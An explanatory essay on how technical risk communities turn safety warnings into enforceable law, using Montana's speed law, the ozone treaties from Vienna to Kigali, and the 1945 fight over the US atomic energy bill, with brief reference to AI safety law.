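# How technical risk communities turn safety proposals into enforceable law: ozone, nuclear weapons, biosafety and AI

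## What does it take for a safety proposal to become enforceable law?

Technical risk communities are groups of experts who identify a danger in a technology and press governments to control it. Atmospheric scientists did this over chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, physicists and seismologists over nuclear weapons and their testing, and biologists over experiments with genes and dangerous microbes. Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) are now trying to do the same. Companies and states have to act on such warnings only when someone with the power to make law turns them into rules, and a rule needs parts that a scientific finding does not supply.

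Political scientists call such a group an epistemic community. Haas (1992) defined it as a network of professionals with recognized expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to the knowledge that policy in that domain requires. The members may come from different disciplines, but they share four things. They hold the same values, which give them a reason to act. They agree about which practices lead to the problem and which policies would relieve it. They agree on how to test and weigh knowledge in their field. They also have a common policy enterprise, a set of practices that they direct at the problem because they think this will make people better off. Highway engineers would qualify if they all thought road deaths worth preventing, traced those deaths to speed and stopping distance, trusted the same kinds of crash data and campaigned together for slower roads.

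In Haas's account, experts gain influence when officials are uncertain about a problem and turn to people who can explain how it works, often only after a crisis has disrupted the officials' habits. If the experts then establish themselves in ministries and international secretariats, their view becomes part of the routine there. But Haas also held that the distribution of power among states strongly affects how far governments follow expert advice, and that politics tends to settle the matter when the experts split into factions. Legal skill is not among the four features, so a group could have all of them without knowing how to draft a legal clause.

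### Eight things a rule must settle

"People should drive safely" is a safety proposal that almost everyone accepts, and the US state of Montana spent decades enforcing something close to it. To turn it into a working rule, a drafter has to answer eight questions:

1. Whom does the rule bind?
2. What triggers the duty?
3. What must the person then do, or not do?
4. What counts as proof?
5. Who checks?
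6. What is the penalty?
7. What legal authority supports the rule?
8. How can someone update it?

The attorneys who write bills for members of the US House of Representatives ask their clients several questions before drafting anything. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel's *Introduction to Legislative Drafting* (2026) lists questions about scope, administration, enforcement, timing and the fit with existing law. It also gives reasons not to write a law at all: nobody can state the policy specifically enough, the enforcement problems are insurmountable, or the constitution prohibits it. Even scope can be hard to word precisely. The guide's example is "Drivers may not run red lights", which lets a lawyer argue that nobody breaks the rule until several drivers run several lights. The guide recommends "A driver may not run a red light."

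Montana's "drive safely" law dates from 1955. The national limit of 55 miles per hour replaced it in 1974, and the state returned to it in 1995, according to *Farewell to the Man Who Gave Montana a Speed Limit*, a retrospective by the radio station KMPT. The Montana Legislature's *Speed restrictions* (1997) answers the first three questions. The law applied to anyone driving a vehicle on a public highway, from the moment they were on one. They could go no faster than was "reasonable and proper", taking into account the traffic, the brakes, the vehicle's weight, the grade and width of the road, its surface and the view ahead. The law also set numerical limits in towns and at night, which it defined as starting half an hour after sunset, but it set none for the open road by day.

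In March 1996, a Montana highway patrol officer followed Rudy Stanko's nearly new Camaro for about eight miles on a dry, almost empty road and ticketed him for driving at a steady 85 miles per hour. Two juries convicted him, but the Montana Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998), the source for these facts. The evidence of his speed was good, but the offense was driving at an *unreasonable* speed, which was harder to prove. The officer had apparently not inspected the brakes or noted the car's weight, two of the factors on the legislature's list, and he offered no opinion on what a reasonable speed would have been.

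About 190 officers enforced the law, each using personal judgment, with no guideline on the speed at which a driver broke it. At the hearing, a judge asked the state's attorney general what speed would certainly be lawful for a sound car on a clear, dry, quiet highway, and he replied that it would depend.

The rule failed on legal authority because of that answer. The legislature's power to regulate traffic was undisputed, but the state constitution's guarantee of due process limits how it may use that power. A criminal law must give an ordinary person fair notice of what it forbids, and it must not leave police, judges and juries to set policy case by case. Montana's courts presume that a statute is valid and require a challenger to prove otherwise beyond reasonable doubt. Stanko still won, by four votes to three, as Deseret News' *Montana's speed law too vague, court says* (1998) reported.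 The court pointed out that the state could still prosecute people for reckless or careless driving if they lost control or endangered others. But the state could no longer punish speed alone without telling drivers what speed was illegal.

The legislature adopted numerical limits the next year. The Montana Legislature's *Speed restrictions* (2023) sets limits of 80 miles per hour on interstates outside urbanized areas, 70 by day and 65 by night on other highways, and 25 in urban districts. Any officer with a radar gun can now prove a violation with one measurement. Numerical limits also let the legislature vary the consequences by speed. Under the 2015 text, insurers could not raise a driver's premium for exceeding the limit by up to 10 miles per hour by day or 5 at night, but the state could record a conviction for exceeding 90 on an interstate.

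The legislature can update the limits by amending the statute, as it did in the Montana Legislature's *HB 312* (2025), which raised limits on national highways that the state had expanded to four lanes. The Montana Legislature's *Establishment of special speed zones and temporary special reduced speed limits* (2023) also lets a commission change the limit at a particular place when an engineering and traffic investigation shows that it is greater or less than is "reasonable or safe". The vague words remain in the law, but a body that can order an engineering study now applies them and gives drivers a numerical limit. The court had hinted at this arrangement when it observed that working out a safe speed takes calculations of sight distance and stopping distance, which are a job for highway engineers and beyond the average motorist.

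### Rules, standards and proxies

Lawyers distinguish *rules* from *standards*. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) explains the difference by when a community decides which conduct is unacceptable. It decides in advance for a rule ("do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour"), usually through a legislature, and afterwards for a standard ("do not drive recklessly"), usually through a court judging the facts of a case. Standards can work well where courts and agencies exist to apply them, because their decisions set precedents that make the standard more precise. Much of American antitrust law grew this way from a short ban on conspiracies "in restraint of trade".

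A speed limit is a *proxy*, something measurable that stands in for what the rule-maker cares about. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, uses an example from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer: "Speed Limit 55" is much easier to follow and enforce than "drive safely". But the limit is *overinclusive*, because it bans some safe driving above 55, and *underinclusive*, because it allows some dangerous driving below it. Which fault a rule has depends on its purpose. The article uses another philosopher's imaginary ban on vehicles in a park to show this. If the aim is to spare visitors from diesel fumes, the ban is overinclusive, because plenty of vehicles emit none. If the aim is to stop loud music, it is underinclusive, because people can carry speakers into the park on foot. A rule whose proxy fits its purpose badly enough will fail to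 serve that purpose, and any legal definition of a dangerous AI system runs this risk.

In *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991), Schauer argued that any rule will fit some cases badly, because a generalization works as a rule only to the extent that officials follow it even when it gives the wrong answer for the case in front of them. A police officer who can ticket everyone driving over 55 mph, and nobody else, can measure speeds but cannot decide which speed is unlawful or whom to excuse. If she is told instead to "ensure safe driving," she makes both decisions. Schauer therefore saw rules largely as ways to allocate power. Scientists who ask for a law requiring "adequate safety" hand the main decision to whoever applies the law, even if they think they are only leaving a detail for later.

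Overinclusive rules are easier to repair than underinclusive ones. If a restaurant has a sign reading "No dogs allowed", letting in a well-behaved guide dog looks like common sense, while using the sign to turn away a bear looks more like inventing a new rule. Schauer thought this contrast depended on one's view of official power, but it suggests that courts will be slower to extend an underinclusive safety law than to narrow an overinclusive one.

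Schauer also distrusted the tidy division between rules and standards, because the precision of a rule's wording doesn't determine how much it constrains people. "Do not eat bats" is specific but constrains almost nobody. Abbott and colleagues credit him with a driving example, in which "drive slowly" could slow traffic more than a limit of 55 if people normally drive at 50 and take "slowly" to mean ten miles per hour less than usual. A loose phrase such as "be honorable" can also be quite definite inside a community that agrees on what honor requires. Similarly, scientists who share tests of evidence may find a term like "proper containment" entirely clear and believe their proposal is finished, when a judge or a company outside the field would have no way to apply it.

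### The forms a rule can take

The legal force of a proposal's wording depends heavily on whether it appears in a statute, a regulation or a treaty. A *statute* is a law that a legislature passes. A *regulation* is a binding rule that an agency makes under power that a statute gives it. Agencies can usually revise regulations faster than legislatures can revise statutes, but regulations have a narrower legal basis. Killion (2021) notes in *Understanding Federal Legislation*, a guide for the US Congress, that an affected party may challenge a federal regulation in court as beyond the agency's authority or as "arbitrary and capricious". A *treaty* binds the states that join it, but they generally need their own laws to bind companies and laboratories.

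A *condition on funding* binds whoever accepts the money, and the penalty for breaking it is losing the money. Congress imposed the 55 mph speed limit this way in 1974, by withholding federal highway approvals from states that allowed higher speeds. A *guideline* is a nonbinding recommendation, but it can become binding. Abbott and colleagues give the example of the World Bank's policies on environmental assessment, which become legally binding once the bank writes them into a loan agreement.

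Putting a rule in a statute does not guarantee that it will be effective. Killion warns that a statutory ban may achieve little unless violations carry an administrative, civil or criminal penalty. A statute that appears to grant people rights may not help them either, since US courts are now unlikely to let private parties sue unless Congress has authorized such suits.

Abbott and colleagues, writing mainly about international agreements, proposed three scales that can be used to compare instruments across all these forms. *Obligation* is the degree to which a commitment is legally binding. *Precision* is how unambiguously it defines the conduct it requires. *Delegation* is how much authority the parties have given to third parties, such as courts or agencies, to interpret and apply the rules and sometimes make more. An instrument can be high on one scale and low on another. The ratings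 below follow Abbott and colleagues' simplified version of the scales.

| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization agreement on intellectual property | High | High | High |
| European Economic Community competition rules | High | Low | High |
| US–Soviet arms control treaties | High | High | Low |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) | High | Low | Low |
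| Agenda 21, a UN plan for sustainable development (1992) | Low | High | Moderate |
| Helsinki Final Act on European security (1975) | Low | High | Low |

Low delegation is a particular problem between states, because where no court or agency has the job of interpreting a vague commitment, the governments it is meant to restrain interpret it themselves. Drafters can soften a binding text in other ways. Most arms control agreements include a clause, copied from the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere but underground, that lets a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. The charter of the International Monetary Fund obliges members only to "endeavor" to adopt certain economic policies.

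None of this measures whether anyone complies, or how demanding the commitment is. Abbott and colleagues left both out of their definition so that researchers could ask separately whether more law produces more compliance. They also did not assume that harder law is better. Abbott and Snidal (2000) argued in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* that governments, firms and activists often prefer softer arrangements. Abbott and colleagues added that imprecision in treaties is generally a deliberate political choice and seldom a drafting failure. A vague clause therefore doesn't show that a scientific community lacked legal skill, because excellent lawyers may have written it for governments that would accept nothing firmer.

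### Legal literacy and legal capacity

*Legal literacy* is knowing what a proposal must contain to work as law and which existing laws it will interact with. *Legal capacity* is the people and bodies who can draft, negotiate, litigate and enforce. A community can have legal capacity without every member being legally literate, and it can borrow much of that capacity. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel drafts for any member or committee of the House, confidentially and without regard to party. The office does not serve the public, so a scientist with an idea for a bill has to persuade a representative first. Interest groups can also give legislators ready-made text, as Killion notes.

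A technical community can rely on legislative drafters for the wording of a law, but someone must first decide what the law should do. The House drafting office describes its work as understanding what members want and putting it into legally effective language. On Montana's roads, engineers could calculate stopping distances, legislators could enact a limit, the patrol could measure speeds and the courts could hear the cases. Nobody had to master all four jobs, but someone had to recognize that the law needed a numerical speed limit.

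The AI safety field is the newest of the communities in this comparison. In *Open Questions in Law and AI Safety* (2024), Arbel, Copus and six other legal scholars define its subject as the study and mitigation of risks to life, bodily integrity, autonomy and the environment from the rapid development of powerful AI systems. They trace its foundations to computer science, philosophy and ethics, with some contribution from legal scholars. They argue that lawyers have a distinctive part to play because they are trained to design rules for complex systems whose behavior is hard to predict. This is a milder case than the claim that the field has too little legal skill, and that its proposals are therefore harder to enforce, easier to evade or more likely to fail in court. The first open question they list is how the law should define the AI system it means to regulate.

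## How did atmospheric scientists get ozone chemistry into a treaty?

The negotiators of the ozone treaties also had to define what they meant to regulate, and they took from 1982 to 1987 to do it. They began with a prediction. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a paper in *Nature* about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and plastic foams. CFCs are so stable that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys them. They drift up to the stratosphere over years, and there ultraviolet light breaks off chlorine atoms. Each atom enters a cycle of two reactions:

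- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first reaction destroys an ozone molecule and the second frees the chlorine atom, which can repeat the cycle many thousands of times. Ozone absorbs most of the sun's UV-B radiation, so a thinner ozone layer would cause more skin cancer and harm crops and fisheries. But in 1974 nobody had measured any ozone loss caused by CFCs, so a government that restricted them would be relying on a calculation.

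### American law moves first

In 1977 the US Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to propose rules for any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere, if the effect could reasonably be expected to endanger public health or welfare. The agency did not have to wait for a measured loss of ozone. In 1978 it banned CFCs from most aerosol sprays under a different statute, the Toxic Substances Control Act. In 1980 it gave notice that it was considering limits on other uses, but it did nothing more for several years.

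The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, sued the EPA in 1984, arguing that the 1980 notice amounted to a finding of danger and so obliged the agency to regulate under the statute. The settlement required the EPA to propose a decision by May 1987 and make a final one by November. American CFC makers now faced a domestic rule that would not apply to their foreign competitors, which made an international rule more attractive to them. The lawsuit depended on both the scientists' prediction and a statute under which a prediction was enough to require regulation.

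### Who sat on the working group

Meanwhile, the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) had started work on a treaty. Government officials who specialized in environmental law had already outlined the elements of a convention, which appear in UNEP's *Extracts from the Report of the Ad Hoc Meeting* (1981). In January 1982 UNEP convened an "Ad Hoc Working Group of Legal and Technical Experts" in Stockholm. UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group of Legal and Technical Experts* (1982) lists the participants and their job titles. Canada sent the head of its foreign ministry's environmental law section, a senior counsel and two people from its Atmospheric Environment Service. The United States sent a State Department attorney and an EPA chemical engineer, among others. The Netherlands sent a professor of biophysics, and Japan sent a public prosecutor. Industry was also present from the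 beginning, with someone from a trade or industry association in both the Swiss and Finnish delegations.

Governments supplied the legal expertise, mostly from their own ministries, and UNEP also had an environmental law unit. The scientists gave four talks at the meeting, on ozone monitoring, atmospheric modeling, alternative technologies and the biological effects of ozone loss. The group then discussed the treaty's structure. Members disagreed about whether the risk already justified controls, but they settled on a framework convention with general duties, to which governments could add annexes or protocols controlling particular substances as the science developed.

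They also agreed to keep scientific assessment, policy recommendations and policy decisions separate. UNEP already had a scientific committee on the ozone layer that could assess the science, and a conference of the treaty's parties would make the decisions. Using the committee raised a legal difficulty because its members included bodies other than states, while an organ of the treaty would consist only of the treaty's parties.

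### What changed between drafts

The longest argument over a single word came that December. According to UNEP's *Report of the Working Group* (1983), one delegation wanted the preamble to state that protective measures "should be based on clear scientific and technical evidence". Another replied that governments were acting on scientific prediction, not evidence. The first delegation eventually offered to replace "evidence" with "considerations". Under the original wording, any government opposed to controls could have cited the preamble and asked for measurements showing ozone loss.

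UNEP's *Revised Draft Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1983) put the new phrase in square brackets, which mark treaty wording that the parties have not agreed on. Drafters later replaced "clear" with "relevant", and UNEP's *7th Revised Draft Protocol* (1987), which lawyers prepared in The Hague, still based its measures on "relevant scientific and technical considerations". The 1983 draft also included a commentary explaining where each bracket came from, and it cut the competing versions of the treaty's general obligation from four to two, one stricter and one more flexible.

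Three years of negotiation produced a convention but no limits on CFCs. UNEP's *Final Report of the Ad-Hoc Working Group of Legal and Technical Experts* (1985) describes the deadlock. Canada, speaking for six countries that included the United States and the Nordic states, proposed a choice of four measures, aimed largely at aerosols. The European Economic Community (EEC) wanted a cap on CFC production capacity. Each side had chosen the measure that would burden it least. Several of the six had already restricted aerosols, and the American expert complained that the European cap was so far above current production that the damage might be done before the cap had any effect. The Europeans answered, also correctly, that an aerosol ban would not limit growth in other uses. A European chemical industry federation presented model calculations that favored the cap.

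The working group sent both texts to the diplomatic conference, which adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer in March 1985 without a protocol. The convention required its parties to cooperate in research and take "appropriate measures", but not to reduce the production of any chemical.

### The list and the mandate

Two months later, Joseph Farman and two colleagues from the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by roughly a third. The models had not predicted this, and nobody yet knew the cause. When UNEP's negotiators met again in Geneva in December 1986, the official opening the meeting mentioned the ozone hole. NRDC attended as an observer and read a statement on behalf of 79 European and American groups.

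UNEP's *Draft Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1986) records that the scientists met separately at that session to decide which chemicals the protocol should cover, and that a question of legal authority came up. UNEP's Governing Council had authorized a protocol on "fully halogenated" CFCs, in which chlorine or fluorine has replaced every hydrogen atom. Halons, the bromine compounds in some fire extinguishers, destroy ozone more efficiently than CFCs do but are a different class of chemical. Half the group thought the mandate excluded halons, while the other half thought a treaty to protect the ozone layer should cover any chemical that depletes it.

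They did agree that the protocol should name other dangerous chemicals as candidates for future control, to warn industry of what was coming. Drafting such a list was outside their competence, so they asked the legal experts how to write it into the treaty. The dispute over scope continued until the final conference. Two months before the conference, UNEP's *Seventh Revised Draft Protocol on [Chlorofluorocarbons] [and Other Ozone-Depleting Substances]* (1987) still had brackets around the substances in its title. The governments eventually included halons.

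In February 1987, Winfried Lang, the Austrian diplomat chairing the talks, asked what "production" and "emission" meant, how to calculate and monitor them, and how feasible each was as a basis for control. Emissions cause the damage, but a refrigerator may leak its CFCs years after they were made, and inspectors cannot measure millions of slow leaks. Canada argued that the delay hardly mattered, because CFCs last so long in the atmosphere and any that are not destroyed eventually end up there. The Europeans wanted to control production alone, since there were few factories to monitor. The United States wanted to control "adjusted production", which meant production plus imports, minus exports and any CFCs destroyed.

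UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987) records how the compromise emerged at the February session. One expert suggested the term "consumption" for production plus imports minus exports. He left out destruction because no working technology for it seemed to exist. Another expert wanted a credit for destruction, to encourage people to invent one. The final treaty kept the first expert's formula and put the credit in the definition of production, where it applies only to destruction technologies that the parties have approved.

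### Ozone depletion potential

The scientists still had to supply a way to compare chemicals. They reasoned that a compound's effect on ozone depends on how fast it enters the atmosphere, how much of it survives to reach and persist in the stratosphere, and how efficiently it destroys ozone there. They combined the second and third factors into a single number, the *ozone depletion potential* (ODP), which compares the ozone destroyed by a kilogram of a substance with that destroyed by a kilogram of CFC-11. Governments could estimate the first factor, the rate of emission, from trade and factory statistics.

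UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987), which covers the April session, lists ozone depletion potentials and rough world production for 1985. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate of how much each substance contributed to ozone depletion.

| Substance | ODP | 1985 production (thousand tonnes) | Weighted production | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | 1.0 | 440 | 440 | 40% |
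| CFC-11 | 1.0 | 340 | 340 | 31% |
| CFC-113 | 0.8 | 160 | 128 | 12% |
| Halon-1301 | 10 | about 10 | 100 | 9% |
| Methyl chloroform | 0.1 | 550 | 55 | 5% |
| Halon-1211 | 3 | about 10 | 30 | 3% |
| CFC-22 | 0.05 | 210 | 10.5 | 1% |

Factories made 55 times as much methyl chloroform as halon-1301, yet the halon accounted for nearly twice as much expected ozone damage. The scientists warned that a protocol covering only CFC-11 and CFC-12 would fail if manufacturers switched to CFC-114 or CFC-115, which are long-lived and have high ozone depletion potentials. They advised governments to regulate all long-lived, fully halogenated chemicals as a group.

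UNEP had also dealt with a disagreement among modelers. Earlier that month, at Würzburg in West Germany, it had groups of them run the same nine control scenarios through their own models. The results mostly differed by less than each model's own margin of error. Mostafa Tolba, UNEP's executive director, told the negotiators that nobody could now oppose regulation on the grounds that scientists disagreed.

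### The formula

The conference met in Montreal from 14 to 16 September 1987. The text it adopted is in UNEP's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987). Its Annex A lists five CFCs in one group (CFC-11, 12, 113, 114 and 115) and three halons in another, with an ODP beside each substance except halon-2402, whose value the scientists had not settled. A country works out its position separately for each group, in three steps:

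1. Multiply the tonnage of each substance produced by its ODP, and add up the results.
2. Do the same for imports and for exports.
3. Consumption = production + imports − exports.

A country that makes 1,000 tonnes of CFC-12 and 500 tonnes of CFC-113, and trades neither, has a weighted total of 1,000 × 1.0 + 500 × 0.8 = 1,400 tonnes. After a 50 percent cut, it may use 700 weighted tonnes in any mix. It could halve both substances, or it could keep all 500 tonnes of CFC-113, which count as 400, and cut CFC-12 to 300. This flexibility mattered to Japan, whose electronics industry cleaned components with CFC-113. If the country had exported 200 of its original 1,000 tonnes of CFC-12 to another party, its consumption would have been 1,200 weighted tonnes instead of 1,400, and the buyer's would have been 200 higher.

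The treaty uses consumption as a proxy for emissions and ozone-depleting potential (ODP) as a proxy for harm. A customs officer or factory auditor can check the tonnages without knowing any stratospheric chemistry, because the parties have already agreed on the ODP values listed in the annex.

The Protocol limited both consumption and production. If it had limited only production, countries without factories would have depended on whatever the existing producers chose to export. A limit on consumption alone would have done little to restrain producers. The Protocol froze both at 1986 levels in 1989, then cut them to 80 percent of those levels in 1993 and 50 percent in 1998. Producers could exceed these limits by a small margin, mainly to supply developing countries. Halons were only frozen, starting in 1992. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year could delay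 the controls for ten years.

The lawyers also had to decide what would happen if the parties could not agree on later cuts. The sixth draft, which Lang put forward in February, offered two versions of the rule. In one, a reduction would take effect if two-thirds of the parties confirmed it. In the other, the same reduction would take effect *unless* two-thirds decided otherwise. A deadlock would block the cut under the first version and let it go ahead under the second. The final Protocol used the "unless" wording for the 50 percent cut.

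### Keeping the treaty current

Annexes can go out of date, and a treaty amendment normally binds only the states that ratify it. In 1982, some experts suggested that amendments should take effect automatically if nobody objected. Others would accept this only for formal and technical matters, and one pointed out that countries that made no CFCs could use a two-thirds vote to amend the convention against the wishes of every country that did. In December 1982, almost every delegation that spoke on a fast-track article opposed it.

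The parties to the Montreal Protocol can use an *adjustment* to change the ozone-depletion potentials and reduction schedules of substances already on the list. They try for consensus first, and if that fails, a two-thirds majority can decide. In the 1987 text, that majority also had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption, so that small users could not outvote large ones. An adjustment binds every party six months after the official notice, even if the party's legislature has not approved it. Adding a new chemical takes an *amendment*, which each state must ratify.

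A change to the limit on HCFCs, a family of temporary substitutes for CFCs, shows how an adjustment works. The operative part of *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*, by the Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol, replaces the words "Three point one" with "Two point eight". The parties adopted it on 7 December 1995 and it entered into force on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1995). The parties had already used adjustments to make far larger changes. In London in 1990 they replaced the 50 percent cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996 for developed countries.

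The decisions rest on regular assessments. In February 1987 the scientists had proposed that 150 to 200 of them review the field every four years, finishing fifteen months before governments needed the results, and that a shorter version for policymakers follow within three months. The Protocol requires the parties to convene expert panels and review the controls at least every four years, starting in 1990. Three panels now cover science, environmental effects, and technology and economics. The technology panel includes many engineers from companies that use the chemicals, who know which substitutes work. In 1989 the parties also accepted an ODP of 6.0 for halon-2402, which the annex had left blank, according to a United Nations report (1989) on their first meeting.

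National law has to keep up with changes to the Montreal Protocol, because the treaty binds states and not companies. The *Revised Laws of Saint Lucia* (Attorney General's Chambers, 2023) reproduce the entire Protocol in a schedule, as amended and adjusted up to 1997. The parties have tightened it several times since.

### Trade limits and compliance

A country that stayed out of the treaty could have built CFC factories and sold to everyone else. The negotiators planned to stop parties from buying CFCs from non-parties, but this looked like discrimination forbidden by the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main world trade treaty. In February 1987, a sub-group on trade provisionally concluded that GATT's exception for protecting human, animal or plant life or health would cover such a ban if the ban was neither arbitrary nor unjustifiable. Several experts added that a ban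 would not discriminate if it exempted non-parties that could show they were obeying the same limits. The sub-group wrote this exemption into its draft article, and the final Protocol has a similar one.

The ban on bulk imports from non-parties began in 1990. From 1993, a party could no longer subtract exports to non-parties from its calculated consumption, so those sales counted against its own allowance.

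Verification was weaker, since each party reports its own production, imports and exports to the secretariat. In April 1987 the Italian representative had praised the European plan because it involved no verification measures. The 1987 text also postponed deciding how to treat violators, and at their first meeting the parties gave a working group of legal experts until 1 November 1989 to propose a procedure. Under the procedure they adopted in 1992, a committee of ten parties hears cases raised by another party, the secretariat or the offending state itself. It can recommend help, a warning or the loss of rights under the treaty. In 1995 Russia announced that it would miss the 1996 deadline. The parties agreed to a later schedule with international funding and restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals in the meantime.

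Atmospheric chemists found a serious violation in the 2010s that the self-reports had missed. Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2018 that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although reported production was close to zero. The next year Matthew Rigby and colleagues used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace about half or more of the increase to eastern China. By 2019 global emissions had fallen back. The treaty defines violations by production, but detecting this one depended on a network of instruments that scientists ran for their own research, and that network covers some parts of the world poorly.

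ODP does not measure a chemical's effect on the climate. The April 1987 table correctly listed HFC-134a, then a possible substitute for CFC-12, with an ODP of zero, and HFC-134a was later used in car air conditioners around the world. It is a greenhouse gas more than a thousand times as powerful as carbon dioxide. The same scientists had asked UNEP to calculate the substitutes' greenhouse effect to help judge which were acceptable, but the Protocol did not control HFCs until the Kigali Amendment of 2016. The amendment uses the original formula but weights each chemical by its *global warming potential* instead of its ODP. Developed countries must cut their weighted consumption by 85 percent by 2036, and most developing countries by 80 percent by 2045. More than 160 parties have ratified the amendment.

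The parties held their thirty-seventh meeting in Nairobi in November 2025. Developed countries pay much of the cost of compliance in poorer countries through a fund the parties created in 1990. Its current budget of $965 million covers 2024 to 2026, so a new budget was due in 2026, as was the next round of panel assessments.

### Did the scientists cause the treaty?

Haas tested his idea of epistemic communities on this case in *Banning Chlorofluorocarbons* (1992). He argued that atmospheric scientists and like-minded officials in UNEP and the US government gathered the evidence, took it to other governments and producers, and affected the timing and strictness of the controls. He thought their most important success was changing the policies of the United States and DuPont, the world's largest CFC maker, because this changed the choices facing everyone else.

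Parts of the negotiating record support Haas. The experts formed a lasting network. Alexander Chisholm of Canada's Atmospheric Environment Service and Henri Heron, a Danish chemical engineer, attended the Stockholm meeting in 1982 and are listed again in UNEP's *List of Participants* (1987) for the February session. The scientific sub-group recommended the ODP values and proposed an assessment every four years, although the United States had been pressing in the negotiations to freeze the chemicals as a group, weighted by their effect on ozone. Tolba used the Würzburg results as Haas would expect.

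James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997) gives a rival explanation, that DuPont stood to gain from a ban. By the 1980s CFCs were a cheap commodity with many producers. Substitutes would cost more and be harder to make, which favored a company with DuPont's research budget, but customers had no reason to buy them unless CFCs were banned. DuPont cut back its work on substitutes around 1980, when the threat of regulation faded, and took it up again in 1986, when the threat returned. It also followed the negotiations closely. Glas's *First Session of the ad hoc Working Group*, an account of the December 1986 session in a scientific journal, came from DuPont's Freon division.

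The timing of DuPont's decisions suggests that profit was not its only motive. In 1986 the company wanted limits on the growth of CFCs, but not the deep cuts that the treaty made. In early March 1988 it was still refusing a request from three US senators to stop production. On 15 March an international panel organized by NASA reported that ozone had already declined over the Northern Hemisphere, and nine days later DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs. The new evidence seems to have been the deciding factor, though the company could afford the phase-out more easily because it expected to sell the replacements. Robert Falkner, in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005), describes an industry divided between producers and users of CFCs, who wanted different things. He argues that companies' real power was their control of technology, which affected how fast governments could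 act. The NRDC suit and DuPont's research budget suggest that the law prompted the search for substitutes at least as much as the substitutes made the law possible.

Commercial interests do explain better than Haas's account why the Americans and Europeans still wanted different rules even though they had the same model results by April 1987. The Europeans exported much of what they made and preferred to control production. They also insisted that the treaty treat the Community as a single unit, and the final text lets its member states meet their consumption limits jointly.

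Karen Litfin objects in *Ozone Discourses* (1994) that intermediaries, such as EPA officials, select and frame scientific knowledge, and that other people can frame the same knowledge differently. At Würzburg, for example, the models gave similar results because UNEP had supplied identical scenarios, so the dispute moved to the scenarios. In the scientific sub-group, an EPA representative thought they underestimated the growth of halons, while European industry representatives disputed the growth rates for CFCs. The models also left out the largest observed loss of ozone, over Antarctica, where a third of the springtime ozone had already disappeared. They predicted that a true global freeze on CFC emissions would hold depletion below 2 percent until 2050. Researchers did not confirm that chlorine was responsible for the Antarctic loss until after the Montreal conference. Litfin argues that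 the ozone hole, though officially outside the negotiations, made delegates more willing to accept precaution.

The 50 percent cut came from bargaining, and nothing in the chemistry singled out that figure. The United States had opened with cuts of up to 95 percent in December 1986, and the EEC was offering 20 percent the following April.

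## How did physicists and seismologists shape nuclear law?

In the autumn of 1945, the physicists who had built the atomic bomb found out that the War Department had already drafted the law that would govern their research. They had a few weeks to stop it, without the government lawyers who would help the ozone negotiators from their first meeting. Seismologists helped enforce a later agreement, the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear weapons tests to 150 kilotons. They had to work out from thousands of miles away whether a particular explosion had exceeded that limit.

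### The bill the scientists stopped

Kenneth Royall, a general in the War Department, and William Marbury, a private attorney whom the department consulted, wrote the first atomic energy bill. According to The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, they worked with the committee that advised President Truman on the bomb, and Truman urged Congress to support the bill on 3 October 1945. The bill, called May-Johnson after its sponsors, gave a commission custody of all fissionable material, plants and technical information, with a full-time administrator and deputy to run it. Civilians would normally hold those two posts, but military officers could in some circumstances. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that anyone who broke the security rules risked ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine.

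Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist who had helped start the bomb project, came across a copy of the bill on a trip to Washington with the physicist Edward Condon. In *Reminiscences*, Szilard recalled giving it to Edward Levi of the University of Chicago Law School, who told him that it was a terrible bill and that they had better stop it.

The scientists had kept quiet since the end of the war because the Army had let them think that speaking publicly might upset international negotiations. An Army colonel had promised that they could all testify once a bill reached Congress. Instead, the House Military Affairs Committee held a one-day hearing on 9 October, heard only the bill's supporters and closed the matter. That same day Arthur Compton, one of the project's senior physicists, told the Chicago group that the War Department had wanted their silence so that the bill could pass without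 "unnecessary discussions". Szilard gave the story to a Chicago newspaper.

He and Condon knew little about Congress, so they took advice from Robert Lamb, the legislative adviser to a federation of labor unions. Lamb sent them to Representative Chet Holifield, who sat on the committee and agreed to fight for them. They also called on James Newman, a lawyer in the White House office that was supposed to steer the bill through Congress. When Newman doubted that they understood the bill, they admitted that they didn't, but said they thought it was a bad one. Newman agreed and pointed to a clause requiring the managing director to keep the assistant managing director informed at all times. He took this to mean that one official would come from the Army and the other from the Navy, and that the two services would not otherwise talk to each other.

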